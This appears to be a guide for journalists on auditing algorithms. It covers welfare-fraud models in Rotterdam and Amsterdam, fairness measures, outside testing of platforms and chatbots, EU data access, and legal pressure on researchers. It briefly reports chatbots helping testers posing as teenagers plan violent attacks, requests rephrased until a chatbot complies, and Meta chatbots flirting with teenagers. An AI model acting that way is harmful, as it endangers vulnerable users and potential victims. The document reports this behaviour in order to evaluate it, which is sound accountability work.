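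Age mattered most, and changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. Setting everyone's Dutch to poor made them about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as setting it to good. When only gender changed, women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as men. Among real people, those with money troubles were more than twice as likely to be flagged as those without.

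The two comparisons sometimes gave very different results. Parents' share of the high-risk group was about 1.7 times their share of the data, but recording everyone as a parent of one child raised the number flagged by only about 9% above the usual tenth. Most of the gap between real parents and other people therefore came from traits that often go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. By contrast, real women scored only about 0.01 higher than real men on average, but changing gender alone produced a gap of almost 0.02, so other differences between men and women offset part of the effect of gender.

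The effects of different traits also added up. The reporters gave everyone in the data the characteristics of a migrant mother, and then those of a single Dutch man. People were more than five times as likely to be flagged with the first set of characteristics.

The model was also inaccurate. The city's own evaluation found it only 50% better at finding fraud than picking people at random. When Rotterdam investigated a random sample of recipients, about 21% had broken a rule, deliberately or by accident. If the improvement held for the whole caseload, about 32% of the people the model selected would have broken a rule, and the other two thirds would have faced an investigation despite breaking none. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed a chart of the model's performance for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing", which is harsher than the city's figure supports.

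One likely reason is that the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. The model relied most heavily on age but had very few young people to learn from.

These tests show that the model gave some groups higher scores, partly because of the traits themselves, but they cannot show whether it was wrong more often about women than about men. That gap may matter less legally for language, because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has said that selecting people as high-risk by language is indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the variables four times before it stopped using the model. Its code also included a script to check whether some groups were over-represented among high scores, but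 the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

### Amsterdam: a model built to be fair

Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to replace a caseworker's first review of each welfare application and decide which ones needed investigation. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding a real problem. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished *MIT Technology Review* story, the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and used only 15 variables, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out obvious proxies such as postcode. It also chose a type of model that people can interpret more easily.

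The city first tested Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and gave them the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

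| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (1 − PPV) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often wrong. The city chose the second measure, the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model also wrongly flagged almost twice as large a share of people with a non-Western nationality as of people with a Western one, and a 14% larger share of men than of women.

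The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few agencies do. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training, a method called reweighting. Among cases that had needed investigation, it gave less weight to those of non-Western applicants and more to those of Western applicants. For cases that had not needed investigation, it did the opposite. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and a high score, which had existed even though nationality was not a variable in the model. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

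In mid-2023, the city then ran a live pilot of Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was barely better at identifying applications with real problems. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, had fared worse after the reweighting, which the city had not checked for.

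Parents were affected because the model used the same 15 variables for everyone, and each was connected with several traits. If the city weakened a variable's effect to help people with a migration background, the model had to rely more on others, some of which happened to count against parents.

The reversal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports does not claim to know the cause. The city had tuned its correction to past applicants, so the correction could have overshot if new applicants differed from them. The threshold was probably also too low, because more than half the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold might have reduced wrongful flags, but would not necessarily have spread them evenly across groups.

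Lighthouse Reports also says that reducing bias by one measure is mathematically guaranteed to increase it by another. This is a stronger claim than Chouldechova's result, which is only that the rates cannot all be equal when groups differ in how often they break the rules. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once. Amsterdam's model did not become more accurate, so it mostly moved errors from one group to another.

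In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted another year to improve it, but conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

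When the pilot stopped, the applications went back to the caseworkers whose bias the city had measured, so the discrimination did not end. The public record also does not reflect the pilot's results. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still states that it assesses applications better than staff do and treats groups more equally.

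### Choosing a measure that fits the harm

The false positive rate is most useful when being flagged harms innocent people, for example by keeping them in jail before trial or sending an inspector to search their homes. Some researchers object that a group with more high-risk members will usually have a higher false positive rate even if the system applies one rule to everybody. They are right that the gap does not prove that the system uses race, but it does show which group's innocent members are more likely to be flagged.

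The false negative rate is more useful when a flag brings help. If a hospital uses a score to offer extra care, the people harmed are the sick patients the score misses.

The positive predictive value matters when officials assume that a given score means the same risk for everyone. In Broward County, about 61% of men with a high COMPAS score reoffended within two years, compared with about 48% of women, according to ProPublica. A judge who assumed that a high score meant the same risk for both would have overestimated the women's risk.

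The share of each group that a system flags is often the only figure available, as in Rotterdam. An agency can respond that one group breaks the rules more often, and without data on outcomes, an analyst cannot disprove this. Amsterdam's measure, the share of a group that is wrongly flagged, can hide errors when most of the group needs investigation. If 90 of 100 people in a group need investigation and the system flags all 100, it has wrongly flagged only 10% of the group, even though it has flagged all 10 people who did not need investigation.

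An analyst should choose the main measure before seeing the results, and write down why, because there are so many measures that at least one will usually show a gap. If the analyst also publishes the underlying counts, critics can calculate the other measures. But no measure can show whether an agency should be scoring people at all. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, opposed Smart Check from the start and argued that it was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

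### Where the analysis goes wrong

The outcome labels may be biased. ProPublica could count only arrests, not crimes, and Chouldechova points out that American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. In Amsterdam, the label was a caseworker's judgement, which the city admitted was open to interpretation.

Suppose that in each of two districts 300 of 1,000 claimants commit fraud, and a system flags 200 of them along with 200 of the 700 innocent people. The system treats the districts identically, with a false positive rate of 29% in each. But inspectors catch every fraudster in the first district and only half in the second. The records count the uncaught fraudsters as innocent, so the second district appears to have 300 wrongly flagged people out of 850, or 35%. Its positive predictive value appears to be 25%, compared with 50% in the first. An analyst using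 these records would report bias against the second district, although only the inspections differed. The best protection is to have inspectors examine a random sample of people equally thoroughly, whatever their scores.

Small subgroups produce misleading gaps by chance. In *Access Denied* (2025), Zaccour, Binns and Rocher simulated audits of a model that flagged black people about 7 percentage points more often than white people. The audit pointed to bias against white people instead in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and in a quarter of samples of 500.

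Amsterdam's pilot was not much larger. If it had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, the women's rate would have been 22% higher. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one pilot in 13. The same relative difference would be stronger evidence if the model wrongly flagged a larger share of both groups. Analysts should therefore report a margin of error beside each rate. They should also say how many groups they compared, because testing 100 subgroups at the usual 5% level can be expected to produce about five false alarms.

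Small groups are a problem for agencies too. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Checking for this means dividing the data into smaller groups. Asking for totals instead of individual records does not necessarily make the problem worse. Zaccour and colleagues found that totals remained reliable in samples of more than 5,000 people, even after the agency added a little random noise to protect privacy.

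Changing one trait at a time can produce profiles that match no real person. If an analyst makes a childless man a parent but leaves his number of children at zero, the model receives a combination absent from its training data, and its output means little. Lighthouse Reports found more than 130 such links between variables in Rotterdam's code and data and changed the linked variables together. Some odd cases remained, such as people over 60 with very young children, so the reporters repeated their tests on artificial data that resembled the original and got mostly similar results.

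Even a well-controlled test of a single trait can mislead if it is the only test. It can show that the model uses gender directly, but women and men also differ in other traits recorded in their files, which affect what happens to them. If the reporters had only switched parenthood on and off, parents in Rotterdam would have looked almost unaffected. Comparing real people shows how often a group gets flagged, so a story needs both tests.

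Finally, an analyst can mistake a proxy for a cause. Poor Dutch raised people's scores in Rotterdam, but this does not show that people with poor Dutch are more dishonest. The city's fraud label included honest mistakes, and people who struggle to read official letters may well make more such mistakes. Past investigations could also have created the link. If anonymous tips uncover more fraud than other methods and neighbours report women more often, a model will associate being a woman with fraud even if men commit just as much.

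Claims about the system need the same caution. Language skill is an imperfect proxy for ethnicity, and Rotterdam pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also have trouble reading. The evidence supports writing that the model gave higher scores to people with poor Dutch and that this probably affected migrants most, but not that the model gave people higher scores because they were migrants.

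## Testing a system from the outside

Rotterdam handed over its model, and Amsterdam ran the reporters' tests on its own records. Companies rarely do either, so anyone investigating a social network, a hiring tool or a chatbot usually has to test it from the outside.

### Choosing a method by what can be seen

Trielli and Diakopoulos (2020) argue in *How Journalists Can Systematically Critique Algorithms* that reporters should choose a method according to what they can see of the system. It also matters whether reporters can choose the inputs, because then they can run experiments.

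| What the investigator has | What they can do | What they still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only, such as an application form or a list of variables | Check for unsuitable data, protected traits and likely proxies | How much each input counts |
| Outputs only, such as scores or search results | Compare groups, or compare the outputs with other records | Which inputs produced a difference |
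| Both, from past records | Estimate the formula statistically | Any input missing from the records |
| Both, with freedom to choose the inputs | Change one thing at a time and compare the results | How often real people meet those conditions |

ProPublica's COMPAS analysis, for example, compared outputs with criminal records.

Journalists had both the inputs and outputs of a Chicago police score meant to predict who would shoot someone or be shot. The city released about 400,000 people's scores along with facts such as their age and arrests, but not the formula. Rob Arthur and a colleague built a statistical model that predicted each score from those facts. It accounted for 98% of the variation in the scores, according to Nieman Lab's *Holding algorithms (and the people behind them) accountable is still tricky* (2018). Younger people and crime victims scored higher, while gang membership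 mattered little, contrary to what the police had said. A reporter who reconstructs a formula wrongly may accuse an agency of something it did not do, and such a close match reduces that risk. But it doesn't show whether the score predicted shootings.

### Paired inputs, test accounts and public pages

In a paired test, the investigator submits inputs that differ in one trait. Bloomberg did this in 2024 by asking OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model 1,000 times to rank eight equally qualified CVs for a financial analyst's job, using names common in different ethnic groups. CVs with Asian women's names ranked first more than twice as often as those with Black men's names. OpenAI replied that businesses often adjust its models before using them, so the test might not reflect its customers' results. That is a fair objection for any particular employer, and testing the employer's own tool would answer it.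 Investigators also need several names for each group, since a single name may also suggest an age or social class, and they should shuffle the CVs in case the model favours whichever is listed first.

Testing a feed that adapts to its user calls for sock puppets, which are fake accounts that software controls according to a script. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* ran more than 100 of them on TikTok. One lingered on sad videos, and after about 36 minutes of watching, 93% of what TikTok showed it was about sadness or depression. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than a bot. This is true, and the figure does not describe a typical user's feed, but the test still showed how TikTok responded to someone who kept watching such videos. It helps to run several accounts with each script, because even accounts with identical scripts will get somewhat different feeds by chance.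 A difference between two scripts means little unless it is larger than that chance variation.

Investigators can use a program to collect publicly visible pages, which is called scraping. In 2020 The Markup collected the results of 15,269 popular Google searches and found that 41% of the first page on a phone went to Google's own sites and answers. Google said such features served users and that it tested them rigorously. The Markup's count could not show whether users preferred them. Investigators who scrape should save each page with the date and time, because the company may change it after they ask for comment. They should also take legal advice if the site's terms forbid scraping.

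### Citizen Browser

Investigators cannot scrape what people see when logged in to their own accounts, so they need volunteers to share it, as OpenSCHUFA's donors shared their credit reports. The Markup set up a panel of Facebook users for this purpose, called Citizen Browser, and published its method in January 2021.

*How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (The Markup, 2021) describes a panel of more than 1,000 paid participants who gave their age, gender, race, location, education and political leanings, and connected a desktop application to their Facebook accounts. The application ran in the background and, a few times a day, recorded what Facebook showed them, whether or not they were using it. Payment gave people a reason to join other than a grievance, which reduces the self-selection problem OpenSCHUFA had. But people who will connect a newsroom's software to their Facebook account for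 money may still differ from those who won't.

Published figures for the panel's size vary because people kept leaving and being replaced. The Markup's *Launching Citizen Browser* put it at around 1,000 at any one time. *How We Built a Facebook Feed Viewer*, also from The Markup, reported that 2,601 people had contributed data between the start of December 2020 and 2 March 2021. Readers need to know how many people were behind each finding, which may be far fewer than the total who ever took part.

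After the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, The Markup compared the news about the riot that Trump and Biden voters on its panel had seen on Facebook. Very few stories had reached both groups. This is good evidence that their feeds differed, but weak evidence that Facebook's algorithm caused the difference, because Trump and Biden voters also have different friends and follow different pages.

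The panel was better suited to checking whether a company had kept a promise. Facebook had said it would stop recommending political groups to its users, and Citizen Browser showed that it was still doing so. These recommendations contradicted the promise, so The Markup did not need a representative sample or an explanation of why two groups of panelists differed. In a later reply to a US senator, Facebook blamed technical problems.

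Facebook also changed its code, which temporarily made it hard for the application to collect data, according to Digiday's *The Markup and Mozilla will track Facebook tracking its (opted-in) users*. Whatever the reason for the change, a panel needs a budget for a programmer to repair the tool for as long as the panel runs.

### Why chatbots are harder to test

A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer once and a dangerous one the next time. One bad answer shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. Companies also update their models without notice, so someone who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different product.

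Choosing the prompts is another difficulty. A tester who rephrases a request twenty times until the chatbot complies has found a real weakness, but most users would have stopped much earlier. Small changes in wording can also alter the answer, which the EBU and BBC list among chatbots' known faults in a guide for developers. A tester should therefore try several natural versions of each question.

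The EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of this kind, with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. They chose 30 questions from what audiences had actually searched for, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", and between 24 May and 10 June 2025 put them to the free versions of four chatbots in 14 languages. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The table combines the percentages in the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with rates of factual inaccuracy calculated from its published counts:

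| | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

News coverage led with the overall figure, that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. The most common problem was sourcing, which included giving no source at all, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly half the answers were false. Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing problem, and without it the overall figure falls to about 34%. Gemini had the lowest rate of significant factual inaccuracy, although it misquoted its sources more often than the others. Its sourcing could be very bad. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical Radio France segment as news and linked to a British newspaper's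 video instead of the segment.

The broadcasters used real questions and did not pick ones they expected the chatbots to get wrong. But they began each prompt by asking the chatbot to use the broadcasters' material where possible, which few members of the public would do, and many lifted the technical blocks that normally keep chatbots off their sites. They also have an interest in the result, since chatbots compete with them for audiences and they want better attribution and more control over how AI companies use their work.

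Reuters asked the companies for comment, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. OpenAI and Microsoft had already said they were working on chatbots' tendency to invent information. By 16 October 2025 OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, which ran the free version of ChatGPT during the test, with a version of GPT-5. People who read the results later that month were therefore probably using a different model from the one the journalists had rated.

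In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in a test it published in February 2025 to 37% in the later test. Some of this improvement may have come from easier questions. Coordinating so many broadcasters meant choosing the questions further in advance, so the later test probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which chatbots handle badly.

In March 2026 CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test designed to find failures. Researchers posed as teenage boys planning violent attacks, using 18 scenarios and ten chatbots. Eight of the ten usually helped, for example with questions about targets or weapons. Google and OpenAI said they had since introduced new models, and Meta said it had made a fix. The result counts chatbots rather than answers, so it does not mean that 80% of answers were dangerous. It also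 does not show how many teenagers ask for such help. But for a harm this serious, it matters that a chatbot gives the help at all, and a company that says it has fixed the problem should expect someone to run the same scenarios again.

### How many repeats are enough

Suppose a newsroom suspects that an update has made a chatbot worse, and the failure rate has in fact risen from 10% to 15%. If the newsroom collects 20 answers from each version, it can expect about two failures from the old version and three from the new. In about four out of ten such tests, the new version would show no more failures than the old one, and the newsroom would miss the problem or even report an improvement.

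The number of answers it needs from each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives the newsroom an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 10% and 15%:

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 682

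The newsroom therefore needs about 700 answers from each version, or 1,400 in all. With only 100 from each, it would have less than a one in five chance of detecting the difference. A larger gap takes far fewer answers, and about 60 from each version would be enough to tell 10% from 30%. If a single chatbot's true rate is 15%, showing that it exceeds a fixed limit of 10% takes about 320 answers.

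These figures assume that each answer is independent of the others. Asking one question 700 times measures the failure rate for that question very precisely but does not show how the chatbot handles other questions. Using more questions helps, but answers to the same question still tend to be alike. Statisticians allow for this when estimating an overall failure rate by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers to each question and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 35 questions, 20 answers to each and a ρ of 0.2, the 700 answers give as much information as about 146 independent ones. Adding questions therefore usually improves the estimate more than repeating the same ones.

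The EBU and BBC had about 675 answers from each chatbot, so the difference between Copilot's 37% and ChatGPT's 36% could easily be chance. Each broadcaster collected only one answer per question from each chatbot in each language it tested, so the results do not show how much a chatbot's answers vary when someone repeats a question. The results also depended heavily on the choice of questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

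Testers should decide what counts as a failure before they see any answers, start a new conversation for each prompt, and turn off any memory of earlier chats. If they are comparing two chatbots, they should alternate between them over the same days. They should record the date, the settings and the model's name. They should also test the product people use. Companies often sell access to the same model through a programming interface, which is a much quicker way to collect thousands of answers, but the public app may have extra instructions or filters.

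### What a result can establish

A good outside test can show that, under certain conditions and on certain dates, the system treated some people differently or failed at a certain rate. A paired test can also show that changing a name changed the outcome, but it can't show whether the model learned this from its training data or somebody at the company wrote an instruction that caused it.

Intent is even harder to establish from outputs. Reporters who saw Meta's chatbots flirting with teenagers could not know that written rules allowed it until they had the document. But an outside test can give a company notice of a problem, and a company that then does nothing for a year can no longer say it did not know.

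Testers cannot measure how many people a harm has reached. *The Wall Street Journal*'s test accounts could show what TikTok recommended to one type of viewer, but only TikTok knew how many teenagers watched in the same way. A journalist would need the company's data to support a headline such as "TikTok floods teenagers with videos about depression".

### Asking platforms for their data

Researchers used to get some of that data through free tools. Twitter, now X, withdrew free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool widely used for research on its platforms, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026). Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act now requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers data.

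The research must be about systemic risks in the EU, which include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health or children. Applicants have to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. The other conditions depend on the kind of data, as the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) set out:

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
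|---|---|---|
| Example | Public posts and their numbers of likes | Posts that users reported, or records of internal tests |
| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations | Researchers at a research organisation, after vetting by a regulator |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform is based, usually Ireland |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | Normally 80 working days |

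Civil society groups and journalists at non-profit newsrooms can apply for public data. AlgorithmWatch's guide *Accessing Public Data from Online Platforms & Search Engines* (2025) is written partly for them. Reporters at commercial newspapers are in a weaker position because a platform may argue that they work for a commercial interest. Most of these applicants cannot get non-public data unless they work with a university, although under the act's preamble a civil society group doing scientific research in the public interest may count as a research organisation.

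Requests for public data have had mixed results. About three quarters of applications to X failed, while TikTok approved about three quarters of those it received, according to Snurblog, the media researcher Axel Bruns's blog. The applicants may have differed, but a gap this large suggests the companies applied the same law very differently. During the 2024 European elections, civil society groups could not systematically monitor debate on all the relevant platforms, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Access Granted*.

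The European Commission fined X in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers. Its decision says that a platform cannot refuse applicants public data solely because they have no institutional affiliation, as Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access* explains. A platform also cannot charge prices that restrict research, reject people for living outside the EU or ban scraping by contract, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. If another platform rejects applicants on one of these grounds, they can quote the decision in reply and complain to the Commission. The Commission uses such complaints to look for patterns but does not settle individual cases. In October 2025 it also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers adequate access.

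Non-public data has been available in principle since 29 October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications for access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had still not approved any by mid-September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference summarised in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

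Three researchers at two Dutch universities applied as soon as the portal opened, asking for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for moderators. The Irish regulator rejected the request in February 2026 because it failed five of seven conditions. The researchers had not proved that they worked at a university, since their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. In their account of the rejection, *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) blame themselves for treating the application like a grant proposal when it was a legal procedure. They advise others to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the beginning. The regulator's decision alone can take four months, so a newsroom would need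 to treat a request as a long project with a university and agree in advance on what the academics may share with it.

*Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026. The duties that come with this listing start four months after a company receives notice, so OpenAI's would start around December 2026. A vetted researcher could then ask for data that no outside test can provide, such as how often real users make the kinds of requests that testers write. But because the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, OpenAI may argue that the duty to provide data covers only ChatGPT's search function.

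## Publishing the findings and withstanding legal pressure

The operator of a system, whether a welfare office or a social network, knows things about it that an outside tester does not. Investigators should therefore show the operator their method and findings before they publish. This is fair to the operator, who also has a strong motive to find the investigators' mistakes.

### Checks before publication

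Sending the operator two letters before publication usually works better than sending one. In the first, the team describes its method, including the dates, the sample and what it counted as a flag or a failure, and asks whether the operator sees anything wrong with it. In the second, the team gives every figure that will appear in the story. An operator that accepted the method in the first letter will find it awkward to reject it after seeing the result. A day may be enough to respond to a quotation, but an engineer needs a week or two to rerun an analysis. The team should save all its evidence before it writes to the operator.

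Someone who took no part in the analysis should then look for errors in it, with access to the raw records as well as the cleaned table. A reviewer who rebuilds the main figure from the raw records, without looking at the team's code, is more likely to catch a mistake like the one that ProPublica and Northpointe both missed in the COMPAS data.

Barenstein could find that mistake because ProPublica had published its data and code. But the published file includes defendants' names and dates of birth. These were public records in Florida, yet anyone can still download the file and look up a named person's arrests. A European newsroom would struggle to justify this under the GDPR, and the calculations don't need names. The newsroom can instead publish its code with artificial records that have the same columns, and share the real records with researchers who sign an agreement.

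Tables of totals can also expose people. If one table shows 41 claimants in a village and another shows that 40 of them have no disability, a neighbour could work out who the remaining claimant is. Merging small groups before publication prevents this.

### When the operator disputes the method but gives no data

Before ProPublica published its COMPAS story, Northpointe wrote that it did not agree the results were correct, but it released its detailed critique only afterwards. Reporters cannot test a general denial, so they should ask which step is wrong and what the correct figure is. They can also offer to send their code to the operator, which would run it on its own records and return only the totals, as Amsterdam did.

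If the operator refuses, reporters can calculate how wrong their data would have to be for the finding to disappear. Suppose they find that a tenant-screening tool rejected 600 of 2,000 applicants (30%) from one group and 360 of 2,000 (18%) from another, and the operator replies that their records are unreliable. To close the gap, 240 of the 600 rejections recorded for the first group (40%) would have to be errors, with no errors in the second. The reporters check 50 of the 600 at random and find two errors. Allowing for chance, the true share is unlikely to be above about 14%. Removing that many would still leave the first group with a rejection rate of about 26%, compared with 18% for the second.

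Some objections are harder to rule out. A company might say that it weighs a factor the reporters cannot see, such as rent arrears. They should then report the gap without calling ethnicity its cause, print the objection, and say that the company declined to provide figures.

### Fake accounts, scraping and the law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and it lets companies sue. If breaking a website's terms of service counted as either, many outside tests would be crimes, because terms commonly ban fake accounts and automated data collection.

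In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics who wanted to test hiring sites for discrimination with fictitious profiles challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., held in March 2020 that breaking such a site's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the act. Since that made the planned research legal, he dismissed the case. His ruling did not bind other courts.

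The US Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The court overturned his conviction, holding that people exceed authorised access when they enter part of a computer that is off limits to them, not when they misuse access they have. It left open whether a contract can put something off limits or whether that takes a technical barrier such as a password.

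Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely for breaking a website's terms of service. The policy gives creating fictional accounts on hiring and housing sites as an example. A later administration can withdraw it, and companies can still sue for breach of contract. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the act. But hiQ had agreed to LinkedIn's terms, so it lost on the contract claim and accepted a $500,000 judgment in 2022.

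Investigators run less risk if they collect public pages without logging in. In 2024 a judge in California ruled that Facebook's terms did not bar the company Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. Getting around a block or using someone else's password is much riskier.

### Projects that platforms stopped

Facebook disrupted two research projects without winning a lawsuit. One was Ad Observer, a browser extension run by researchers at New York University, through which thousands of volunteers shared the political advertisements they saw. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the researchers stop. In August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its advertising archive and to CrowdTangle, halting much of their other research.

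Facebook's privacy argument against the extension was weak. The company said the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to it, and that a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obliged it to act. An FTC official replied within days that the order did not rule out good-faith research in the public interest. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had also reviewed the code and found that the extension did not collect users' personal posts or information about their friends.

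For AlgorithmWatch's project on Instagram, about 1,500 volunteers installed an add-on that recorded their feeds. Early results suggested that Instagram favoured photographs showing bare skin. In May 2021, Facebook told the group that the project broke its terms and collected data about other users without their consent, and mentioned a "more formal engagement" if they could not resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue and, as a small non-profit that could not risk a lawsuit, ended the project that July. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

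Companies have good reason to worry about data that leaves their platforms. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, got information on up to 87 million Facebook users from an academic whose personality-quiz app had been installed by about 270,000 people. Clearview AI built a face-recognition service for the police from photographs it scraped from social networks. A platform cannot easily tell from its traffic whether a scraper belongs to a university or to a company like Clearview.

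A research team can address many privacy objections by deleting other people's details on the volunteer's own computer, before any data reaches the team's server. It can also have outsiders inspect the software before launch, as The Markup did with Citizen Browser.

### X's suits over critical reports

A strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP) is meant to silence or exhaust a critic rather than to win on the merits. The claimant's motive is hard to prove, so courts and legislators look at whether the claim is weak and targets speech on a public matter.

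X, Elon Musk's social network, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in July 2023. Kolodny reports in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out* that X accused the group of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. X claimed that CCDH had broken X's terms by scraping posts, and that this had cost X tens of millions of dollars in advertising. It did not sue for defamation, which would have meant showing that CCDH's reports were false.

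A federal judge in California dismissed X's lawsuit against CCDH in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". Advertisers had reacted to what CCDH published, not to how it collected the posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University that supported CCDH in court, had argued that companies should not be able to use contract claims to recover damages for reputational harm. The judge also rejected X's claim that CCDH had misused another organisation's login to a commercial analysis tool. He did so because X had not shown the kind of loss the computer-misuse act requires, so his ruling doesn't mean that borrowing a login is legally safe. X appealed, and it is unclear whether the appeals court has ruled.

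In November 2023 Media Matters, an American non-profit that monitors the media, reported that advertisements for well-known brands were appearing next to pro-Nazi posts on X. In its complaint against the group, X said Media Matters had used an account that followed only extremists and big brands, and had refreshed the page until the pairings appeared. X also said hardly any other users saw some of them. Media Matters maintains that its report was accurate. Both accounts could be true, since screenshots do not show how often such pairings happen. Testers can largely avoid this dispute by publishing how they set up the account, how often they refreshed the page, and what share of the advertisements appeared beside extremist posts.

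X sued Media Matters in Texas, and Media Matters tried to move the case to California. The trial judge refused, but in July 2025 an appeals court told him to reconsider (Bloomberg Law, *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters’ Texas to California Bid*, 2025). He refused again in September (Koenig, *Media Matters Again Denied Transfer Of X's Nazi Posts Suit*, 2025). On 23 April 2026, after a lengthy dispute over the documents, a judge ordered Media Matters to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*, 2026). It is unclear whether the case has progressed since. Such an order could do more damage to a newsroom with confidential sources than the eventual verdict.

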